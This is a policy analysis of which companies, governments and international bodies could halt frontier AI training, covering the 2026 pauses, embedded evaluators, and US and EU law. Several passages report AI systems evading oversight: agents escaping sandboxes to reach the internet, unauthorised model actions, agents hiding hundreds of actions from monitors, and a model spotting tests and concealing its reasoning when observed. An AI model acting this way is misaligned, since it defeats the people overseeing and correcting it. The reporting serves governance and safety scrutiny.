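OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The directors had no legal duty to increase profits, an arrangement Altman had helped design to shield AI development from commercial pressure. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts that Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity, campaigned for his return. He was back in five days, and two of the directors who had fired him resigned.

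Since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has appointed the company's directors. The foundation's safety and security committee can order safety measures, up to halting a release. Managers have more freedom over training and internal use than over releases. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal safety group makes recommendations, and chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision.

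Anthropic divides control among its founders, a trust and the board. Its seven co-founders jointly hold one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a majority of the seven decides how to vote it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Four people can therefore outvote all the other shareholders on these matters. The independent Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors but can't directly dismiss CEO Dario Amodei, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* Trustees who wanted to stop a training run would have to replace directors and rely on the new ones to act.

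The board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names its members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* concludes from the company's prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) says it is unclear what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders were no longer devoted to safety.

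Google has no comparable trust or foundation. Demis Hassabis runs its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, under Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the board of the parent company, Alphabet. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry extra votes.

### The pauses of 2026

Managers appear to have made all five main decisions to stop or delay work. Two of these decisions affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

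| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Who decided, and what ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face attack and the hacking ability of its new model, Astra | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | OpenAI, after tightening security and running more safety tests |
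| Anthropic, August | Two incidents it reported in late July, including unauthorised actions by its model Mythos 5 | Some training of unreleased models, and work on new product features | Several weeks | Anthropic, which set security criteria that reassigned teams had to meet before returning |
| OpenAI, September | A research model used a configuration error to reach the internet | Training of its most capable models, and internal work in which they used tools | 11 days, to 1 October | OpenAI, after repairing its defences and barring internet access |
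| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The model was more persistent, and did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Public release only | Indefinite | OpenAI, after its researchers raised concerns; it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 26 November |
| Anthropic, next model | No specific incident | Pretraining, the first stage of building a model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic; still in force in early December |

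OpenAI's August measures began on the 7th, when the company said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra and paused some of the work on it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) gives the dates of the longer halt. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic's pause, which the company disclosed only afterwards. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

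OpenAI paused frontier model training in September and promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as quoted in NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). To test its defences, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October but didn't announce the details until 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders had no good way of knowing whether the pause was still in force.

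Anthropic has also delayed releases. It held back a Mythos model from February to June, and Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's October estimate that the company probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. These delays slow customers' access, but Anthropic can keep using the models in its own research.

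Neither Google nor xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, appears to have announced a comparable halt to training. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker reports. Google may have delayed some work without announcing it, but its rivals could not have known that when they decided whether to stop.

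OpenAI's two halts to training add up to about 25 days, and Anthropic's latest delay is at least 42 days. Both are much shorter than the extra year or two Amodei wants for safety research. The companies kept other work going during each halt, so these totals overstate the time they gained.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and determine for itself that the risks had changed and that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

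In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main safety policy. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).

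If a careful developer stops alone, a careless one may take the lead, so both clauses have a safety rationale as well as a commercial one. But Amodei says the leading American companies are usually a few months apart at most. If that is too little to count as a significant lead, Anthropic's condition for pausing will rarely be met. OpenAI's clause could spread low standards, because one company's careless release would permit a second to relax its safeguards, and a third could then cite the second.

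Anthropic has done more than its policy requires. In June the company wrote that the world would benefit from being able to "slow or temporarily pause" AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Mowshowitz reads its October prospectus as still treating pacing, apart from embedded evaluators, as something the whole industry must do together. He also finds that the business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Yet the company delayed pretraining and adopted its 14-day waiting period without requiring anyone else to follow, and it is free to reverse both decisions.

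### Embedded evaluators in practice

In September Anthropic and then OpenAI promised embedded evaluators access close to an employee's. OpenAI had already tried a more limited arrangement over the summer. The terms have varied a great deal:

| Arrangement | Team | Access | What the evaluators may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August | One researcher each | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort on site | A broad summary. OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. |
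| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people | Company laptops, office space, and tools broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Assessments without prior approval. Anthropic may redact only certain categories, and METR may object publicly. |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Two reports. OpenAI may ask to redact confidential evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. |
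| Transluce at OpenAI, from November | A six-week assessment | Selected models, alignment tests and researchers | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. |

In the summer pilot, OpenAI received an unpublished 61-page report, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. The pilot showed that outsiders can find serious problems when a company gives them access, but it did not show that anyone can require the company to prove it has fixed them.

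METR's arrangement at Anthropic, described in CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, comes closest to the promise. It is also the only arrangement in the top level of Anthropic's three-level system. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

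Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, has a clearer conflict of interest. Anthropic pays for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators wrote an open letter against such commercial ties. An evaluator with other business at stake may hesitate to publish something that would anger its client, even if its contract allows it.

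At OpenAI, the dispute is mainly about access. On 16 November the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes all four but finds their access "nothing like employee level". The evaluators can't read OpenAI's Slack messages, OpenAI limits whom they may talk to, and none is responsible for checking whether it keeps its safety commitments. METR's first assessment covers misbehaviour in one large training run, although METR had proposed a broad survey.

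Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also consider the terms a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why the company was negotiating at all. All three had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation, and OpenAI said it fired them for improperly sharing information. The firings give them a reason to resent OpenAI, but the published terms support their main complaint.

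Companies have a legitimate reason to limit access, because an evaluator could reveal trade secrets to a rival. OpenAI's rule about interviews shows how companies can protect secrets without silencing evaluators altogether. Apollo may not publish what an OpenAI employee tells it in an interview unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

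As far as their public terms show, none of these arrangements lets an evaluator stop a training run. The company still makes the decisions, though the arrangements can help others judge them.

### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts often condemn agreements to limit output regardless of the companies' motives. No court has ruled on a joint limit on AI training, so nobody knows whether judges would treat one this strictly. Two older cases suggest that they could.

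In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The court ruled that the society could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was unsafe. A promise by several AI companies to stop training until their models were safer would rest on a similar claim.

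In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, accusing them of conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls, and they settled. Pollution controls would have protected the public, whereas an AI pause would hold back a technology that supporters of the pause consider dangerous. A court might care about that difference, but few company lawyers would want their company to be the first to test it.

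Companies have several other legal options. Each can pause on its own, and they can share safety research or help write common standards, provided they don't use this work to hide a deal to restrain competition. Publicly offering to slow down if rivals do the same is riskier, because an antitrust enforcer could read the offer as an invitation to collude. Amodei therefore asks for government help with coordination in his September plan.

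Antitrust law doesn't stop one company from pausing alone, but financial commitments make a long pause expensive. The Los Angeles Times puts Anthropic's non-cancellable commitments for chips and data centres at roughly $500 billion, some of them lasting ten years. Spread evenly over ten years, that is almost $1 billion a week, which Anthropic would still owe during a pause. Delaying one training run would idle only part of this capacity, because the company can use the rest to serve customers or do safety research. It also had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, so it can afford a six-week delay.

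Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, but ordinary shareholders can't vote out its leaders over a delay. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance investors' interests against a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that this status might lead some investors to value the stock less. But the shares closed 15.9% higher on the day Amodei announced the pretraining delay, according to WPXI, though index funds also had to buy that day.

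A longer pause could also bring pressure from employees and investors. Employees own shares, and OpenAI's staff helped reverse their board's decision to fire Sam Altman in 2023. Anthropic will also need more computing power, and investors who can't outvote the founders can still refuse to finance it. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, says Anthropic is asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capabilities could outpace safety.

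### How much to leave to the companies

Companies can react faster than any regulator and with better information. OpenAI knew which model had reached the internet in September, which systems the model had used, and what other work carried the same risk. The company could stop that work without proving anything to a court.

Anthropic also acted quickly in February 2025, when its safety staff feared that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), citing Bloomberg, reports that Amodei ordered more tests even though rivals were about to release models and he was closing a multibillion-dollar funding round. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than feared, and Anthropic released it. A formal review might have taken much longer to reach the same conclusion.

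The same executives have a financial interest in ending a pause early or never starting one. OpenAI's release of Astra is the most troubling example. Rodriguez reports that the model recognised about half of its safety tests as tests, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, but the company released it anyway. The August pause had given OpenAI time to test Astra, but nobody outside the company could make it wait for a clear result.

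Executives have no mandate to accept a risk on everyone else's behalf. OpenAI acknowledged this in June, writing that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately determine the rules. Amodei, whom Mowshowitz quotes, also rejects self-regulation "as a complete solution".

Events in 2026 suggest that companies will pause for days or weeks after an alarming incident, and sometimes without one. Those events give little reason to expect companies to pause voluntarily for a year, or to pause simply because AI is doing too much of the research. So far, only Anthropic's 14-day rule directly restricts the feedback loop.

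An outside body could decide whether training can restart without slowing a company's decision to stop. OpenAI could have halted training just as quickly in September even if independent evaluators had been required to confirm the repairs before it restarted on 1 October. But this check might have prolonged the halt while Google was preparing to release new models. OpenAI would have had much less reason to resist the check if Google had faced it too.

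## What the United States government can stop

No federal official has clear legal power to make an American company stop training a model or using one in its own research. The government has more control over releases, mainly through the export controls it used against Anthropic's Claude Fable. Congress could create the missing powers by passing a law. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but President Trump has vowed to veto their legislation.

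In the table, "arguable" means that a lawyer could make a serious case that the government has the power, but no court has ruled on whether it applies to AI development.

| Body and source of power | Training run | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| President, under his June order and September accord | No | No | No |
| President, under the Defense Production Act | Arguable, by diverting chips to defence work | Arguable, in the same way | Doubtful |
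| President, under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Doubtful without a foreign party | Doubtful without a foreign party | Arguable for foreign customers |
| Federal government, under export controls | Not directly | Arguable where foreign staff have access | Yes, for foreign users |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No | No | No |
| Federal Trade Commission | Only to remedy unfair or deceptive conduct | Same | Same |
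| Congress, by passing a law | Yes | Yes | Yes, within free-speech limits |
| California and New York, under their present laws | No | No | No |

### The order, the accord and the task force

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It deals mostly with hacking. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

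All of this is voluntary. The order specifies that its section on frontier models authorises no mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. But that limit applies only to that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing authority. A president who wanted to stop a model could still try to use a different law.

The arrangement also largely fails to cover recursive self-improvement. The 30 days come before a planned release, so they don't apply to a model that a company keeps for its own research. The tests measure hacking rather than skill at AI research, although the two overlap enough that the agency would probably cover most frontier models.

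The framework was still unpublished on 9 September, when a coalition of advocacy groups urged Trump to release it. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), supports safe innovation but argues that the government must review frontier systems openly. Secrecy prevents outsiders from telling whether officials treat all companies alike.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, points out. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the wording. Each company promises four layers of control:

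- technical controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

Unlike the June order, the accord covers training as well as deployment. It lists hacking, biological and chemical threats, and unauthorised access to computer systems as risks, but not AI research that runs too fast for people to supervise. It also sets no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. If an auditor found that a company had lost control of a model, the company's own directors would decide what to do.

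Supporters of a law can cite the accord's statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Because Trump signed the accord, it is harder for him to argue that any statute on the subject would be unreasonable.

On 4 October, President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). The force has 120 days, or until about 1 February 2027, to examine AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the government should do. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will also consult the public, including religious organisations and consumers.

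The force can coordinate agencies but has no power of its own to stop anyone. Its tasks include finding better ways to use existing legal powers to respond to AI incidents, so its report could revive interest in older statutes. But Clayton does not sound eager to slow the industry. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

### Emergency and defence statutes

A president can't close a private laboratory simply because he thinks the national interest requires it. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War, because no law gave him that power. To stop a training run, a president would therefore need a statute that covers AI development.

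The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the most discussed candidate. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes how a president might use it:

1. The government makes companies accept contracts that it considers necessary for national defence.
2. It also takes control of how suppliers distribute the materials, services and facilities that the work requires, including computing power.
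3. Other developers can't get enough chips for a frontier training run, so the government's own project becomes the only one.

This would amount to a ban on private frontier training without formal nationalisation. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading of the act appears to allow it, but notes that people dispute whether it would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

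The act would be a better tool for taking over AI development than for ending it. The president must find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence before controlling its general distribution. He could make that finding about chips that a military project needed, but the finding would be hard to defend if the government then left the chips idle. A court might also doubt that Congress meant a law about supplying the armed forces to include the power to halt an entire industry.

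The closest precedent is President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which used the Defense Production Act to require companies to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order is some evidence that a president can use the act to demand information, but not that he can use it to stop a training run.

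The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is mainly a sanctions law. A president must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. He can then block transactions in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. The law is poorly suited to stopping an American company from training a model on its own chips in Texas, because the danger comes from inside the country. A government lawyer could cite foreign investors, foreign customers or the risk that foreign spies steal the model, but each argument would justify stopping a transaction more easily than stopping research.

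In February 2026, the Supreme Court read the act narrowly, holding that the power to regulate imports in an emergency did not let Trump impose tariffs. The justices who ruled that way may also be unlikely to conclude that the act authorizes a pause on domestic research.

Export controls have a firmer legal basis, because Congress gave the government broad authority over technology that leaves the country. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States can also count as an export. Frontier developers employ many foreign researchers, so a strict control on an unreleased model could disrupt its internal use. But a company could continue by giving access only to its American staff. Export controls are therefore a strong tool for preventing a model's release, but they can't be relied on to stop an intelligence explosion inside a single company.

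### Agencies that test and investigate

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the national testing centre for AI. The government called it the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It tests models by agreement with the companies that build them, and it can't require a company to submit a model or to act on a bad result.

A draft bill that circulated in the House in June would have given CAISI some authority. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), CAISI's director would have licensed "independent verification organizations". Large developers would have had to hire one to audit them, and all frontier developers would have had to report serious safety incidents to CAISI. The draft's auditing provisions would not have given CAISI the power to license models.

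The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand documents from companies and take them to court for unfair or deceptive practices. It has made companies delete algorithms they built from improperly obtained data. If a developer publicly promised certain safeguards and didn't use them, the commission could call that deception and ask for an order restricting the work.

Breaking the voluntary accord could therefore have legal consequences, because its signatories have now made public promises about monitoring and audits. The argument is untested and applies only to companies that break their promises. The commission would have much weaker grounds for acting against a developer that described its automated research honestly, however dangerous the research was.

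### What the new Congress can do

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, according to *Democrats win the US House and Senate*, an Associated Press report carried by WSVN. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, where three seats are not yet counted.

If every member votes and the Democrats stay united, a bill needs the following support:

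| Step | Votes needed | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | None |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | Up to 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |

Trump responded to the defeat by posting a picture of a red cap with "VETO" on it. He was less absolute in a New York Times interview quoted in Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026), saying that Democrats "have to come to us" but that he was open to working with them on good ideas. A bill that builds on the accord has some chance, but one that most Republicans oppose will almost certainly fail.

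Congress can still investigate AI companies without the president's signature. A House or Senate committee can issue subpoenas by itself, and incoming Democratic chairs have promised investigations, including into how companies disclose safety incidents. A subpoena could give lawmakers evidence that companies have kept private about their internal use of AI, but it can't halt a training run.

The most developed bill on frontier AI is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The bill grew out of the June draft, according to the think tank FAI's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*.

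The bill's stated purpose, in the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is federal oversight of both development and deployment. Its emergency power would work in four steps:

1. The secretary of commerce finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* gives the threshold as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage.
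2. The secretary suspends the model's development or deployment.
3. The developer may ask for a fast hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order.
4. If the developer still objects, it can go to the federal district court in Washington and then appeal.

Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per day, and wilful violations would be crimes, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The draft that Anthropic circulated in October used the same figures for deaths and damage, but the department would have had to persuade a judge before stopping a model. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary stop the model first and defend the decision afterwards, which makes more sense if the danger is imminent.

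The imminence requirement makes the power a poor fit for an intelligence explosion. Each model in a series could speed up development of the next without any of them being about to kill 50 people. By the time the secretary could show that a disaster was close, the company might have a system that no order could control. A power aimed at the feedback loop would have to apply earlier, for example when automated research passed a set speed or when a company could no longer show that people were supervising that research.

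The bill would also limit the president's power. Its emergency power would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so a future president could not easily bypass the hearing by using the Defense Production Act for the same purpose. This should appeal to people who fear selective enforcement, but other officials would have fewer ways to respond if the secretary refused to act.

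Trahan is now rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her new version would require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. The bill would then cover the feedback loop, though only through reporting. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would place a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

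Unless the FRONTIER Act passes by early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and its route through the new House is uncertain. The bill, H.R. 9925, went to two committees, Energy and Commerce and Science, Space, and Technology. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, has not ruled out a separate committee on AI, but some incoming chairs oppose one because they would lose some authority. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee but lost the leadership election to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position.

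A separate committee could develop more expertise and hold all the hearings in one place. But a select committee has only the powers the House gives it, so it might not be able to send a bill to the full House. A faster route is to add provisions to must-pass legislation, such as the annual defence bill, in which House leaders of both parties want to include chip export controls.

### The fight over preemption

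Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. It matters because states have passed the main American laws aimed at frontier developers, while Congress has passed none. A federal law that overrode these state laws and put little in their place would leave less control over AI than exists now.

Supporters of preemption have tried several routes. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) and the other sources below give this sequence:

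- **July 2025:** The Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- **December 2025:** Trump signs Executive Order 14365, which sets up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and withholds some broadband money from states whose laws it considers onerous.
- **March 2026:** The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
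- **June 2026:** The draft Great American AI Act proposes to override state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports.
- **July 2026:** The FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new obligations on developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.
- **November 2026:** Trahan proposes to let state laws stand if they protect people more than the federal law does.

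Under settled law, only the Constitution, Congress, or an agency using authority that Congress has given it can preempt state law. The president can order federal lawyers to sue a state but can't cancel the state's law by executive order. The FTC's authority to preempt state law is disputed. In July, the commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly displace laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, replied that the commission has no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

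The administration has had some success against state AI laws without winning in court. In February, the White House wrote to Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill on frontier AI. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it then died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) is about the bill's author, the Republican Doug Fiefia, who later unseated a state senator. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law before any court had ruled on the suits that xAI and the Justice Department had brought against the act. Pressure may not have been the only reason for the outcome in either state.

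Trahan's proposal is called floor preemption because the federal law sets a minimum that states may exceed. If Congress gave companies five days to report a serious incident, New York's 72-hour deadline would still apply, but California's usual 15-day deadline would not. If the federal rule were also a ceiling, companies would have five days in every state. Deadlines are easy to compare, but a court would find it harder to decide whether a state law that required faster reports and fewer audits met the federal minimum.

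Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, wants one national standard. He argued in a debate on 1 December that inconsistent rules are especially costly for smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That concern is reasonable for laws on chatbots or age checks, but it has little force against laws that apply only to training runs above 10^26 operations, because hardly any small business can afford one.

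Fiefia, who also spoke, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep issues like fraud and children's safety with the states. But he opposed a three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". In June, he and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter against the freeze. Their case is strongest while Congress has no law on frontier AI. A strong federal law would weaken it, because California and New York can't easily supervise a company that moves its research to Texas.

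### What the state laws reach

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. New York's governor agreed to sign the act after lawmakers accepted changes that brought it close to California's law. A similar bill failed in Utah.

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Time allowed to report a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers that train above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; protect whistleblowers | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
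| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers above a similar threshold | Publish a safety framework; report to a new state office | 72 hours |
| Utah, HB 286 (failed) | Developers above 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties from $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety plan and, for large chatbots that minors may use, a child protection plan; let whistleblowers sue | 15 days |

California's law covers internal deployment. A large developer must explain in its framework how it handles catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must also send the state's emergency office a summary of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months. But the company does the assessments itself, and no official has to approve them before the company starts using a model.

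A three-month interval would be short enough at the start of an explosion but too long later. In Chan and colleagues' illustration, the seventh doubling of software quality takes less than a month. The fines are also small, at most $1 million for a violation of SB 53, which is about a thousandth of what Anthropic's commitments for chips and data centres come to in a week.

Neither state can stop a model under these laws, though both came close to having that power. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or to use it for anything beyond training and testing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden companies to deploy such a model, but the later changes removed the ban.

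States may try again. Democrats now hold 30 governorships and gained full control of six more state governments in November. Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress. California has the most influence, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered there. It could probably forbid dangerous work within its borders, but companies could then do it elsewhere.

### Who should hold a power to stop

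Congress would have to assign any new power to an agency or official. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar want a cabinet department, and Representative Khanna wants a licensing agency. Amodei would let a qualified agency block training, while the FRONTIER Act relies on the commerce secretary.

The Commerce Department would be the quickest option because it already exists and includes CAISI. But it also promotes American industry, and its record on chip exports gives critics some reason to doubt it. By May 2026, it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 225,000 for two companies that are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military firms. Its agents had also spent months investigating an Nvidia customer for suspected smuggling when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure.

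A new agency would have a single job and no industry to promote, but it would need time to hire experts, who now work mostly for the companies. Licensed private auditors could provide some of that expertise quickly. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify models and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits over injuries. But such a system could also encourage companies to look for the most lenient auditor, so the government would need to withdraw licences from auditors that missed serious problems.

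Hastings-Woodhouse considers a more drastic arrangement, in which the government brings the development of human-level AI into one project under its direct control. She takes no position on whether it should, but if it did, she would want Congress to create a board of technical experts whose decisions the project must follow. The project would need the board's approval to train a new model or give an existing one wider permissions.

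Under her plan, the board would limit how much authority AI systems could have over automated research, and human oversight would have to increase as the systems sped up the research. Either leaders or technical staff could trigger an emergency pause. Staff would report to the board at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed an ability on a prescribed list. Reporting thresholds would be well below those for stopping, to give the board time to act.

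Urgent warnings would go through a channel modelled on CRITIC, the system that American intelligence agencies use to alert the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

The proposed board would come closer than any existing body to having both the information and the authority to interrupt the feedback loop. But it would govern only the central project, so private developers would have to stop comparable work or come under its control. The plan would also give one government control of the most powerful AI. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a careless or insecure project could damage national security more than leaving AI with the companies would.

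A board's independence would also depend on who could dismiss its members. In 2020, the Supreme Court ruled that a president may fire the single director of a federal consumer-finance agency at will, even though Congress had tried to prevent it. The head of a new AI department or agency would probably have no better protection. Congress could give a board's members fixed terms and require a reason for their removal, but a president might challenge those limits in court. A president who wanted training to continue could then try to replace the people responsible for stopping it.

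## What other governments and international bodies can stop

Outside the United States, the European Union has the strongest legal powers over American frontier developers, because it can fine them and take their models off the European market. It is unclear whether the EU can act against a model that a company uses only for its own research in California. The United Nations Security Council could in principle bind every country, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

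### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". These include loss of control, hacking, and biological and chemical weapons, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its powers cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* explains.

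The Commission acts through its AI Office, usually in this order:

| Step | When the Commission can take it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance talks | At any time | Ask questions informally |
| Information request | When it needs to check compliance; it must give a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline | Demand documents |
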